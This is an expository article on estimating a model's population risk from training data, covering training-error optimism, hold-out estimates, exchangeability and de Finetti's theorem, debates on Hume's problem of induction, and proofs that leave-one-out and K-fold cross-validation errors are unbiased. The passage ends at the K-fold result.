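# Estimating population risk from training data: exchangeability and leave-one-out arguments

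## Population risk and why training error understates it

The population risk of a predictive model is its average loss on new data from the source that supplied its training data. Nobody can compute it directly, because it depends on data that nobody has collected yet. The training error, which is the model's average loss on the points used to fit it, can be computed but is usually lower than the population risk. Statisticians and machine learning researchers therefore evaluate models on points that were not used in training. The simplest method is to set some data aside once, while leave-one-out and K-fold cross-validation refit the model repeatedly so that every point is held out once.

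### Picking mangoes

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it will be good to eat. Both features are numbers between 0 and 1 (dark green to dark brown, rock hard to mushy), so each mango is a point $x$ in a square. Each mango also has a label $y$, 1 for good and 0 for bad, which the shopper learns only by eating the mango. The pair $z=(x,y)$ represents the mango and its label together.

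The mangoes eaten so far are the *sample*, $S=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$. The *population* is the probability distribution $P$ that mangoes at this market come from. The usual assumption is that the data are *i.i.d.*, independent and identically distributed: each mango is a separate draw from the same $P$. That is a real assumption about the market, and a stall that clears one overripe crate on a Tuesday breaks it. (A weaker condition, exchangeability, asks only that reordering the points leave their joint distribution unchanged.)

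A *model* $h$ is a rule that gives a prediction for every possible $x$, such as a line across the square that labels everything on one side good. A *learning algorithm* $A$ takes a sample $S$ and returns a model $A(S)$, for example by finding the line that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. The *loss* $\ell(h,z)$ measures how badly $h$ predicts at $z$. For good-or-bad labels, the natural choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a quantity such as weight, the squared difference between prediction and truth is common.

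With these in hand, the population risk of a model is

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\,[\ell(h,Z)].$$

Under the 0-or-1 loss this is the probability that $h$ misjudges the next mango. The model is fixed in this formula, and only the new mango is random. The average risk at size $m$ is

$$r(m)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(A(S_m))],$$

where $S_m$ is a random sample of $m$ points. Imagine a great many shoppers who each eat $m$ mangoes and then run the same algorithm. They end up with different lines, each line has its own $R(h)$, and $r(m)$ is the average of those. The training error, finally, needs no population at all:

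$$\hat R_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,Z_i).$$

$R(h)$ is the risk of one fitted model, while $r(m)$ is the average risk of a procedure at a given sample size. A good deal of confusion about cross-validation comes from mixing them up. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains that the fitted model's risk is random because it depends on the sample drawn, while the average risk is a fixed number that depends only on the procedure, the distribution and the sample size. The lecture notes *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* add that a procedure well suited to the population can still produce a poor model from an unlucky sample. A shopper who has one fitted line cares about $R(h)$, whereas somebody writing a guide to learning about mangoes cares about $r(m)$. Authors use "test error" for either quantity, and sometimes for the error on a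 particular test set.

$r(m)$ usually falls as $m$ grows, but no theorem guarantees this for every algorithm. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of curves that plot error against training-set size, describes peaking, in which the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. For the Fisher classifier, a classical linear rule, peaking is worst when the number of training points equals the number of features.

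### Where the optimism comes from

Suppose the shopper's aunt has always said to buy brown mangoes. Her rule $h$ was fixed before anyone tasted the sample, so each loss $\ell(h,Z_i)$ has expectation $R(h)$, and their average, the error on the sample, is an unbiased estimate of $R(h)$. This argument no longer holds when the shopper uses the sample to choose the rule.

Take an algorithm that returns the model $\hat h$ with the lowest training error in some set of candidates, and let $h^*$ be the candidate with the lowest population risk. Since $\hat h$ minimises the training error, $\hat R_S(\hat h)\le \hat R_S(h^*)$ on every sample. Now average over samples. The right-hand side becomes $R(h^*)$, because $h^*$, like the aunt's rule, does not depend on the sample. And no candidate has a lower risk than $h^*$. So

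$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_S(\hat h)]\;\le\; R(h^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[R(\hat h)]=r(n).$$

On average, the chosen model's training error is at or below the lowest risk any candidate achieves, and its true risk is at or above it. The model was chosen partly because it predicts well and partly because it happens to fit this sample. That luck lowers its training error but not its expected error on new examples.

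A larger sample does not automatically stop training error from understating population risk. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that the standard concentration results, which guarantee that an average over many independent points is close to its expectation, do not hold for evaluation on training data. Those results require a fixed model, but $\hat h$ depends on every point in the sample.

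For squared error one can say exactly how large the gap is. Bradley Efron, a statistician, named it *optimism* in 1986, and Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, give a short derivation. Keep the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ fixed, and let each label be a true value plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Next to the training labels $y_i$, imagine a second set $y_i'$ with fresh noise at the same inputs. Expand both squares and subtract. The labels $y_i$ and $y_i'$ have the same mean and variance, so nearly everything cancels. What survives is that the fitted value $\hat f(x_i)$ is independent of $y_i'$ but not of $y_i$:

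$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\big(y_i'-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2-\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2=\frac2n\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

The covariance measures how much each prediction follows its own label, including the label's noise. Training error generally understates population risk because the noise in each training point affects both which model is chosen and how that model is scored.

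Suppose the shopper predicts the weight of every mango by the average weight of ten. Each label enters that average with weight one tenth, so the covariance is $\sigma^2/10$ and the optimism is $2\sigma^2/10$. The training error averages $0.9\sigma^2$, and the error on new mangoes averages $1.1\sigma^2$. Least squares regression with $p$ coefficients has optimism $2\sigma^2p/n$, and averaging the $k$ nearest neighbours gives $2\sigma^2/k$. An algorithm that ignores the labels has zero optimism. Optimism is negative only if an algorithm, on balance, pushes its predictions away from the training labels, and such algorithms are rarely useful.

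### Nearest neighbours and coin flips

The *one-nearest-neighbour* rule predicts, for a new mango, the label of the most similar mango in the sample. Suppose each mango is good with probability one half, independently of the other mangoes and of its own colour and softness. No two mangoes in the sample match exactly, so each one is its own nearest neighbour, and the rule reproduces every label. The training error is 0. The next mango's label is independent of the sample, so any prediction is wrong with probability one half. The population risk is therefore $R(h)=0.5$ for every model here, and $r(m)=0.5$ for every $m$, so a larger sample does not help.

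*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a milder version in which the labels carry some information. Nine mangoes in ten are good, again regardless of features, so calling every mango good has risk 0.1. One-nearest-neighbour errs whenever exactly one of the new mango and its neighbour is bad, which happens with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$. A vote among the nearest 100 would almost never produce a bad majority, so its risk is close to 0.1. Its training error is also close to 0.1, while the single neighbour's is 0, so a shopper who compared the two by training error would pick the worse one.

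Neural networks can do the same thing with photographs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, then trained them again with every training label replaced by a random one. The results below are for two of their networks, trained without data augmentation or weight decay, which are both common defences against overfitting.

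| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three-layer perceptron | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer perceptron | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time. Every value in the training column is the same, so we cannot use it to tell a useful classifier from a mediocre one, or either from a lookup table. Language models behave similarly. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained transformers on purely random data, where there is nothing to generalise, and every model with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely.

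A model with zero training error can still be good. The Inception network in the top row, for example, is a decent classifier. But when labels are noisy, zero training error guarantees a gap between training error and risk. If even the best possible rule errs with probability $q$, then a model that fits its sample perfectly has a training error of 0 and a risk of at least $q$, so as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the gap is at least $q$ however much data there is. The model's risk can still be almost exactly $q$, the lowest any model can achieve.

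The size of the gap is also less predictable than the regression formula suggests, because the formula keeps the inputs fixed, while a real shopper encounters new mangoes. *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* states that training error is even more optimistic when the inputs are new, which is true for least squares but not for some models that fit their data perfectly. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) consider a model that passes through every noisy training label and still approaches the true function elsewhere. At the training inputs, its predictions contain the old noise and new labels contain fresh noise, so its error is $2\sigma^2$. At new inputs, its error approaches $\sigma^2$. Since the training error is 0 in both cases, the optimism is smaller for new inputs. Optimism also need not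 keep growing with model size. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) describes it as rising to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit all its data, after which it can fall again. Correcting a training error therefore requires knowing a lot about the algorithm and the noise, and no standard correction works without that knowledge.

### Setting some mangoes aside

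The alternative is to keep the noise that chooses the model apart from the noise that scores it. Suppose the shopper has eaten 200 mangoes. She shuffles the records, trains on $m=150$ of them to get a model $\hat h$, and computes the average loss of $\hat h$ on the other $k=50$:

$$\hat R_{\text{hold}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=m+1}^{m+k}\ell(\hat h,Z_i).$$

This is the *hold-out* estimate. Lei traces the idea to a 1931 study by Larson, who had noticed that regression equations look more accurate than they are on the data used to fit them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the idea the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

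The *bias* of an estimate is the difference between its average over repeated samples and its target. An estimate is *unbiased* if its bias is zero. The hold-out estimate is unbiased for $R(\hat h)$. Once the 150 training mangoes are fixed, so is $\hat h$, and it was chosen without using the remaining 50, just as the aunt's rule was chosen without using any of the sample. Each held-out loss therefore has expectation $R(\hat h)$, and so does their average. This holds for any algorithm. On the coin-flip labels, for example, one-nearest-neighbour would score close to its population risk of 0.5 on the held-out mangoes.

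The argument requires the held-out points to be independent of everything that shaped the model. *Estimating the risk with a test sample* counts the tuning of settings as part of training. If the shopper tries ten values for the number of neighbours and keeps whichever does best on the 50 held-out points, those points are no longer independent of the model.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true risk. If the true risk is $R(\hat h)=0.2$ and we hold out a single mango, the estimate is either 0 or 1. It averages 0.2, so it is unbiased, but it is always off by either 0.2 or 0.8. Its *variance*, the average squared distance of an estimate from its own mean, is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. With 50 held-out mangoes, the variance drops to $0.16/50=0.0032$. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.057, so estimates of 0.15 and 0.25 would both be unsurprising.

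The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Somebody who looked at no data and always answered 0.25 would have a bias of 0.05, no variance, and an average squared error of 0.0025. This is lower than the average squared error from holding out 50 mangoes. The shopper would need to hold out more than 64 to do better than the guess, though only a person who already knew the risk could know that the guess was good.

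Holding out mangoes also shrinks the training set, so the hold-out estimate describes a model trained on 150 mangoes instead of all 200. If the shopper retrains on all 200 and reports the old estimate, she is reporting the risk of a different model, usually a slightly worse one. Holding out fewer mangoes narrows that difference but makes the estimate noisier. To halve the standard deviation of 0.057, she would have to hold out four times as many mangoes, which is all 200, and would have none left for training.

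## Exchangeability

The case for held-out mangoes assumed that all the mangoes were independent draws from one distribution. Much of that case survives on a weaker assumption, that any mango could have changed places with any other without affecting the probabilities. Random quantities $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are *exchangeable* if, for every reordering $\sigma$ of the numbers $1,\dots,n$,

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\overset{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

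where the sign means that the two sides have the same joint distribution. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if this holds for its first $n$ members, whatever $n$ is. When each $Z_i$ is simply good or bad, the probability of a sequence then depends on how many good mangoes it contains and not on where they fall. It also follows that every $Z_i$ has the same distribution, and that every pair has the same joint distribution as every other pair. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made the idea famous in the 1930s, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Induction* credit the logician W. E. Johnson with defining it in 1924, as the "Permutation-Postulate".

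I.i.d. data are exchangeable because independence makes their joint probability a product, $P(A_1)P(A_2)\cdots P(A_n)$, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. However, exchangeable data need not be i.i.d.

### Two urns

A crate holds three good mangoes and two bad ones, and the shopper eats them in random order. The probability of a good one followed by a bad one is $\frac35\cdot\frac24=\frac3{10}$, and the probability of a bad one followed by a good one is $\frac25\cdot\frac34=\frac3{10}$. Each of the ten possible orders of good and bad has probability $\frac1{10}$, so the sequence is exchangeable, but it is not independent. The second mango is good with probability $\frac35$, just like the first, but if the first was good, this probability drops to $\frac24$. The covariance between the two (counting good as 1 and bad as 0) is $\frac3{10}-\frac9{25}=-0.06$.

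The *Pólya urn* has dependence of the opposite sign. It starts with one white ball and one black. After each draw, the ball goes back together with a new ball of the same colour, so early luck feeds on itself. Here are the probabilities of drawing two whites and a black:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| white, white, black | $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12}$ |
| white, black, white | $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24=\frac1{12}$ |
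| black, white, white | $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24=\frac1{12}$ |

Any particular order of $w$ whites and $b$ blacks has probability $w!\,b!/(w+b+1)!$, which depends only on the counts. The tenth ball has the same probability of being white as the first, although the urn's contents change with every draw. The covariance between two draws is $\frac13-\frac14=\frac1{12}$.

### De Finetti's theorem

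De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the full statement. As $n$ grows, the proportions among the first $n$ points settle down, with probability one, to a limiting distribution $F$. This limit is itself random, and if $\pi$ is its distribution, then for every $n$

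$$\Pr(Z_1\in A_1,\dots,Z_n\in A_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^n F(A_i)\,d\pi(F).$$

So drawing $F$ once from $\pi$ and then drawing every point independently from that $F$ produces a sequence with the same distribution. For the Pólya urn, the long-run share $\theta$ of white draws determines $F$, and $\pi$ makes $\theta$ uniform between 0 and 1. Two whites and a black in a given order then have probability $\int_0^1\theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac1{12}$, which agrees with the table.

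Cosma Shalizi's notes *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) use a mixture with two components. Somebody picks one of two coins with equal probability, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. Each toss has probability one half of being heads. But after two heads, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the first coin, and the probability of a third head is $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.7$. The tosses are therefore dependent when the coin is unknown, even though they are independent given the coin.

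The theorem fails for finite sequences, as the crate shows. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, recall that the covariance between two points in an infinite exchangeable sequence equals the variance of the mean of $F$, so it cannot be negative, but the crate's covariance is $-0.06$. A crate with one good mango and one bad shows the failure more clearly. A mixture would have to give probability zero to drawing two good mangoes, which forces $\theta=0$, and probability zero to drawing two bad ones, which forces $\theta=1$.

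This matters little if the sample is a small part of the crate. Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that the distribution of the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable points is within $2ck/n$ of some i.i.d. mixture, where $c$ is the number of values a point can take. The distance is total variation, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions. For ten good-or-bad mangoes from a crate of 10,000, the bound is 0.004. If a point can take infinitely many values, the bound becomes $k(k-1)/n$, which is 0.009 in this example. The main step in their proof compares sampling with and without replacement. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis use the same connection in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) to derive new bounds that do not depend on the size or dimension of the space of possible values.

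### What population risk means now

With i.i.d. data, $P$ was fixed and $R(h)$ was a number. With an infinite exchangeable sequence, the distribution that the points come from is the random $F$, and the risk of a fixed model is random too:

$$R_F(h)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h,Z_{n+1})\mid F].$$

In the notes *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data*, population risk is the limit of the model's average loss along the whole sequence, which comes to the same thing. But there is a rival, the expected loss on the next point given the points so far:

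$$q_n(h)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h,Z_{n+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n]=\mathbb{E}\,[R_F(h)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n].$$

A Pólya urn shows how $q_n(h)$ and $R_F(h)$ can differ. Let $h$ predict white every time, and suppose the first three draws were two whites and a black. The urn now holds three whites and two blacks, so $q_3(h)=\frac25$. The risk $R_F(h)$ is the long-run share of black in this run of the urn. Given the three draws, that share has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2, so it could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. The next draw changes $q$ to $\frac13$ if it is white or $\frac12$ if it is black, while $R_F(h)$ does not change. The two converge as $n$ grows because the predictive distribution approaches $F$, a result included in Fortini and Petrone's account.

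Pestov (2010), in *Predictive PAC learnability*, took $q_n$ as the target. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, one asks how many points it takes to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Pestov used de Finetti's theorem to show that what is learnable from i.i.d. data remains learnable from exchangeable data, though his bound requires more data. To bring the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, it requires the i.i.d. sample size that would give 0.05 with 99.5% confidence.

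Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, think this is the wrong target because it moves with every observation and averages over sources of data that the learner will never meet. They want the learner to care about the future of the sequence that supplied the training data, which means $R_F$. The guarantee then carries over without loss, and the proof takes one line: if the probability of failure is at most $\delta$ for each $F$, it is at most $\delta$ on average over $F$. This seems right for a shopper who will use her rule at one stall for years. But a shopper who must bet on a single mango does not know $F$, and the fair price of her bet depends on $q_n$.

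Averaged over all the data, $q_n(h)$ and $R_F(h)$ have the same expectation, so for an unbiasedness proof the choice makes no difference. It makes a large difference to the spread. In the Pólya urn, the share of black among $n$ draws has variance

$$\frac{1}{6n}+\frac1{12}.$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error given $F$, and the second is the variance contributed by $F$ itself, which more data from the same run cannot reduce. Lin and colleagues make the same split for MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on many academic and professional subjects. Questions on related subjects draw on overlapping knowledge, so error bars that treat the answers as independent are hard to defend. But if the goal is only to estimate the full MMLU score from a random subset of its questions, the shared component can be ignored, because it enters both the subset average and the full average and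 cancels when they are compared.

### Judgement, lottery or finite population

Statisticians disagree about what kind of claim exchangeability is, and therefore about what would be evidence against it. De Finetti took it to express a person's information. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with an urn of fixed but unknown composition. Someone who thinks the order of the draws is uninformative will assign the same probabilities as if a lottery with distribution $\pi$ had chosen the composition, although no lottery took place. The mixture over compositions describes the person's uncertainty, and Fortini and Petrone warn that the usual phrase, "i.i.d. given $F$", can mislead readers into thinking there is a true $F$.

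Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, built an account of statistics on this view. For them, inference goes from the units in the data to a new unit, and it relies on the judgement that the new unit is exchangeable with the old ones. Their best argument is a pair of examples with identical numbers but different conclusions. In the first, 50% of 40 treated patients recover, against 40% of 40 untreated patients, yet the untreated do better by ten percentage points among men and among women separately. This happens because most of the treated patients were men, who recover more often. The treatment therefore seems a bad choice for a new patient. In the second example, the treated and untreated patients are replaced by white and black varieties of a plant, recovery by a high yield, and sex by height (tall or short). The white variety yields more overall but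 less within each height, and Lindley and Novick would plant it. A new white seed is exchangeable with the earlier white seeds because its height is not settled before it grows, whereas a new patient already has a sex and so is not exchangeable with the mostly male treated group.

A shopper who holds firmly to exchangeability must make the same prediction after twelve bad mangoes followed by twelve good ones as after the same 24 in a jumbled order. She has ruled out in advance that the stall might be improving. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, accepts this and regards exchangeability as a decision to ignore everything about a population except the values in the sample. He argues that this is often convenient and sometimes fair, but that because a decision can be unwise without being false, exchangeability is hard to refute.

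Randomizing the order better justifies assuming exchangeability. If the shopper numbers the mangoes in a crate and orders them with a random number generator, the sequence is exchangeable whatever the mangoes are like and whatever she believes about them. Likewise, randomly shuffling 200 records before splitting them makes the 150 training mangoes and the 50 held-out ones exchangeable. The shuffle does not guarantee that a mango arriving next week is exchangeable with them, because that mango was not included.

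Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and drop the distribution altogether, at least for predictions about people. Suppose that, among millions of borrowers, only three share a very favourable profile, and two of them happen to default. If the "true distribution" is just the record of the whole population, the true probability of default for that profile is $\frac23$, and no lender would want to learn it. In place of a distribution they put a finite set of $l+k$ points, from which $l$ go into training, and they count. If the candidate rules have VC dimension $d$ (the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way) and $k\ge l>2/\varepsilon$, then the share of possible draws in which some rule's error on the remaining $k$ points differs from its training error by more than $\varepsilon$ is below

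$$9\,\frac{(2l)^d}{d!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}.$$

For straight lines across the shopper's square, $d=3$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 training mangoes the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, but with 15,000 it is about 0.002.

This theorem is purely arithmetic and involves no probability. To conclude that the shopper's own sample is probably one of the good ones, somebody must treat the possible draws as equally probable, which Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge in a footnote is a notion of exchangeability. Their argument therefore needs no underlying distribution but still relies on symmetry between draws. An identity they take from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. For a fixed model, the gap between its error rate on a sample of $l$ and on the whole population of $N$ has size $|\rho|\,\sigma\sqrt{(N-l)/l}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard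 deviation of the individual losses and $\rho$ is the correlation between a point's loss and its inclusion in the sample. Choosing the sample by a fair lottery makes $\rho$ zero on average. Without a lottery, even a small correlation can matter. If 100 mangoes are taken from 10,000 and the model errs on a fifth of the 10,000, then $\sigma=0.4$, and a correlation of 0.01 shifts the estimate by about four percentage points.

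### What counts as one point

All of these views require a list of units to reorder. Gelman (2019), in *Data partitioning as an essential element in evaluation of predictive properties*, points out that you can't leave one out until you have defined what "one" is. Predictive evaluation needs this definition, but ordinary Bayesian inference does not, since the formula for the posterior treats the data as a single object. Gelman therefore prefers to say that leave-one-out assumes the relevance of a data partition, and thinks it is not quite right to say that it relies on exchangeability. The two descriptions seem compatible, because exchangeability is also defined relative to a choice of units.

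The choice of what to leave out can change the estimated error. Suppose mangoes come in crates of ten, and every crate is either entirely good or entirely bad, with equal probability. The shopper predicts each mango from the others in its crate, and guesses if she has tasted none of them. Leaving out one mango at a time gives an error of 0, which is correct for another mango from a crate she has already opened. Leaving out one crate at a time gives an error that averages one half, which is correct for a mango from a new crate. A commenter on Gelman's post who works with patient data from several hospitals said he leaves out whole clusters to learn how a model will do elsewhere.

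### Hume's problem

In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. This expectation assumes that nature is uniform. A priori reasoning cannot establish that assumption, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it.

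Henderson suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to formalise the assumption that the past resembles the future, since it treats tasted and untasted mangoes alike. If $\pi$ is also uniform, as in the Pólya urn, then after $w$ good mangoes out of $n$, the next is good with probability $(w+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. For example, 90 good mangoes out of 100 give $91/102\approx0.89$.

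Symmetry alone does not get that far, though. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, imagines somebody who gives equal credence to every possible sequence of black and white among 101 ravens. After seeing 100 black ravens, this person still thinks the last one as likely to be white as black. Those credences are exchangeable, being the same as for tosses of a fair coin. Schwarz also asks whether all counter-inductive credences violate exchangeability. For finite sequences they do not. Somebody who is certain that exactly one of the 101 ravens is white, and has no idea which, has exchangeable credences, and after 100 black ravens is certain that the last is white. (In an infinite exchangeable sequence this cannot happen: a black raven never makes the next one less likely to be black.)

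Rougier's Histogram Theorem gives the missing condition for finite populations, without involving $F$. After you have seen $n$ ravens, $w$ of them white, the condition compares the probabilities you assigned beforehand to two possible totals for $n+1$ ravens, the present counts plus one black and the present counts plus one white. If the larger probability exceeds the smaller by at most a fraction $\beta$, then the add-one prediction $(w+1)/(n+2)$ is within $\beta/2$ of your own. The person with the fair-coin credences and the person expecting one white raven both had strong opinions about the totals before seeing any ravens, so the larger probability is 101 times the smaller for the first, and the ratio is infinite for the second.

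Richard Jeffrey, in *Probabilism and Induction*, argues that probability theory solves Hume's problem, and his argument assumes even less than exchangeability. If you have the same estimate for each of several quantities, and you know the average of the first few, then your estimate for the average of the rest must equal it. For example, you can estimate a stranger's weight by putting ten people who seem similar on a platform scale and dividing the total by ten. As Jeffrey points out, your estimates must still be equal after the weighing. The person expecting one white raven had equal estimates at the start but unequal ones at the end, so the theorem does not apply. Jeffrey also considers the objection that using your initial opinion as a datum begs the question. He replies that the critic's "information" is only another opinion, held with full confidence. This reply defends consistency but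 gives no reason to begin with equal estimates.

According to Schwarz, the philosopher Brian Skyrms answers that exchangeable credences over almost any classification will lead a person to project past frequencies. But different classifications give conflicting predictions. Call a raven "blight" if it is among the first 100 and black, or comes later and is white. A person who projects blight from 100 black ravens expects the next one to be white. Schwarz concludes that if nothing makes that person irrational, the subjectivist has given in to the sceptic. Colin Howson, as Henderson reports, concedes the point and makes a weaker claim, that inductive reasoning is sound given appropriate premises, as deductive reasoning is, and that some of the premises for induction must be empirical. This reply best fits the use of held-out data, where the symmetry is a premise and the estimate is only as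 well supported as that premise.

Donald Williams and David Stove tried to do without such a premise. They argued that most large samples closely match their population, so the sample at hand probably does too. Henderson describes two objections. Several critics hold that this step requires random sampling, although defenders answer that having no reason to suspect a bias is enough. Ian Hacking objects that a procedure can be right most of the time without its result being credible on each occasion. Drawing the sample by lottery would satisfy the first group of critics, but only for the mangoes in the lottery. Next year's mangoes cannot be picked this year, so for them the symmetry remains an assumption.

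## Why the loss on a held-out point is unbiased

The shopper has eaten $n$ mangoes, and we now grant her the assumption that they are exchangeable. She leaves out mango $i$, trains on the other $n-1$, and records the loss on the mango she left out:

$$L_i=\ell(A(S_{-i}),Z_i),$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the sample without $Z_i$. On average over samples, this single number equals $r(n-1)$, the average risk at size $n-1$, whichever mango she leaves out.

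### The swap argument

Suppose the shopper trains her model on the first $n-1$ mangoes and scores it on the last one, $Z_n$. Because $Z_n$ played no part in the training, its expected loss is that of a new mango under a model trained on $n-1$, so $\mathbb{E}[L_n]=r(n-1)$. For i.i.d. data, this follows from the earlier definition of $r$. If the data are only exchangeable, we can define $r(m)$ as the expected loss on the next point of the model trained on the first $m$, and the equality then holds by definition.

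Now let mango $i$ and the last mango trade places in the list. By exchangeability, the new list has the same joint distribution as the old one. "Train on the first $n-1$ entries and score the model on the last" is a fixed recipe that turns any list into a number, and a fixed recipe has the same expected result on two lists with the same distribution. In the new list the last entry is $Z_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(A(Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1},Z_n,Z_{i+1},\dots,Z_{n-1}),\,Z_i\big)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(A(Z_1,\dots,Z_{n-1}),\,Z_n\big)=r(n-1).$$

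The left-hand side is the expected loss on mango $i$ of a model trained on all the other mangoes, with $Z_n$ in $Z_i$'s place.

This proof has four premises:

- The $n$ points are exchangeable.
- The shopper uses the same algorithm whichever mango she leaves out.
- The algorithm has no access to the mango that will score its model.
- The loss has a finite expectation. This is automatic for the 0-or-1 loss, but it can fail for squared error if extreme values are common enough.

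The argument holds for any algorithm, however bad. It also doesn't matter that she has already eaten the held-out mango $Z_n$. If next week's mango $Z_{n+1}$ is exchangeable with the first $n$, it can replace $Z_n$ in the argument without changing any expectation.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* argues in the other direction. It starts with $n$ training points and one new point, swaps the new point with each training point in turn, and concludes that $r(n)$ is the expected leave-one-out error on $n+1$ points. A bound on the leave-one-out error therefore also bounds the average risk. In *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019) call this equality well known and credit it to a 1994 paper by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth.

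### The shorter proof for independent data

If the data are i.i.d., we can skip the swap and condition on the training points, as we did for the hold-out estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S_{-i}),Z_i)\,\big|\,S_{-i}\big]=R(A(S_{-i})).$$

Averaging both sides over $S_{-i}$, which consists of $n-1$ independent draws from $P$, gives $\mathbb{E}[L_i]=r(n-1)$ again.

The first step of this proof shows that the held-out loss is unbiased for the risk of the particular model that was trained. This is a stronger result than the swap argument gives, which is only an average over training sets. The first step also places no condition on the training points. The shopper could pick 150 training mangoes for their looks, and a separate random draw from the market would still give an unbiased estimate of her model's risk. Only the second step, which replaces the average of $R(A(S_{-i}))$ with $r(n-1)$,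 requires the training points to be a random sample too.

The shorter proof needs the held-out point to be independent of the others, which exchangeability does not guarantee. Suppose the shopper eats four mangoes from the crate of three good and two bad, then predicts that the fifth will match the majority, or be bad if there is a tie. If she has eaten three good mangoes and one bad, the fifth is bad and she predicts good. If she has eaten two of each, the fifth is good and she predicts bad. She is always wrong, so $r(4)=1$. Conditioning on the first four mangoes and treating the fifth as a fresh draw, good with probability $\frac35$, would give the wrong answer, because the first four determine the fifth. But the swap argument still works. The majority rule is wrong about each of the five mangoes when that mango is left out, so the leave-one-out error is also 1.

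An infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, so we can use the shorter proof by conditioning on the limiting distribution $F$ as well as on the training points. For finite collections such as the crate, only the swap argument is available.

### Leave-one-out and K-fold cross-validation

One held-out loss is a very noisy estimate, so the shopper repeats the exercise for every mango and averages. The result is the leave-one-out error:

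$$\hat R_{\text{loo}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(A(S_{-i}),Z_i).$$

Each term has expectation $r(n-1)$, so their average does too:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{loo}}]=r(n-1).$$

The terms are not independent. Any two of the models share $n-2$ training points, and each mango helps to train every model except the one it is used to test. This dependence doesn't change the expected value of the average, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however the terms are related. For example, if $X$ is 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin and $Y=1-X$, then $X$ determines $Y$, but $\mathbb{E}[X+Y]$ is still $\frac12+\frac12$. Dependence does affect the variance of a sum, and so how far a single leave-one-out error is likely to fall from its mean.

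Leave-one-out requires $n$ rounds of training. K-fold cross-validation requires only $K$. The shopper divides her mangoes into $K$ blocks $B_1,\dots,B_K$ of equal size, trains on all but one block, and scores the model on the block she left out:

$$\hat R_{K}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{K}{n}\sum_{i\in B_k}\ell(A(S_{-B_k}),Z_i).$$

Here $S_{-B_k}$ is the sample without block $k$, and $K/n$ is one over the size of a block. The proof hardly changes. Move block $k$ to the end of the list, which is another reordering, and every mango in it becomes a new point for a model trained on the first $n-n/K$. Therefore

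$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_K]=r(n-n/K).$$

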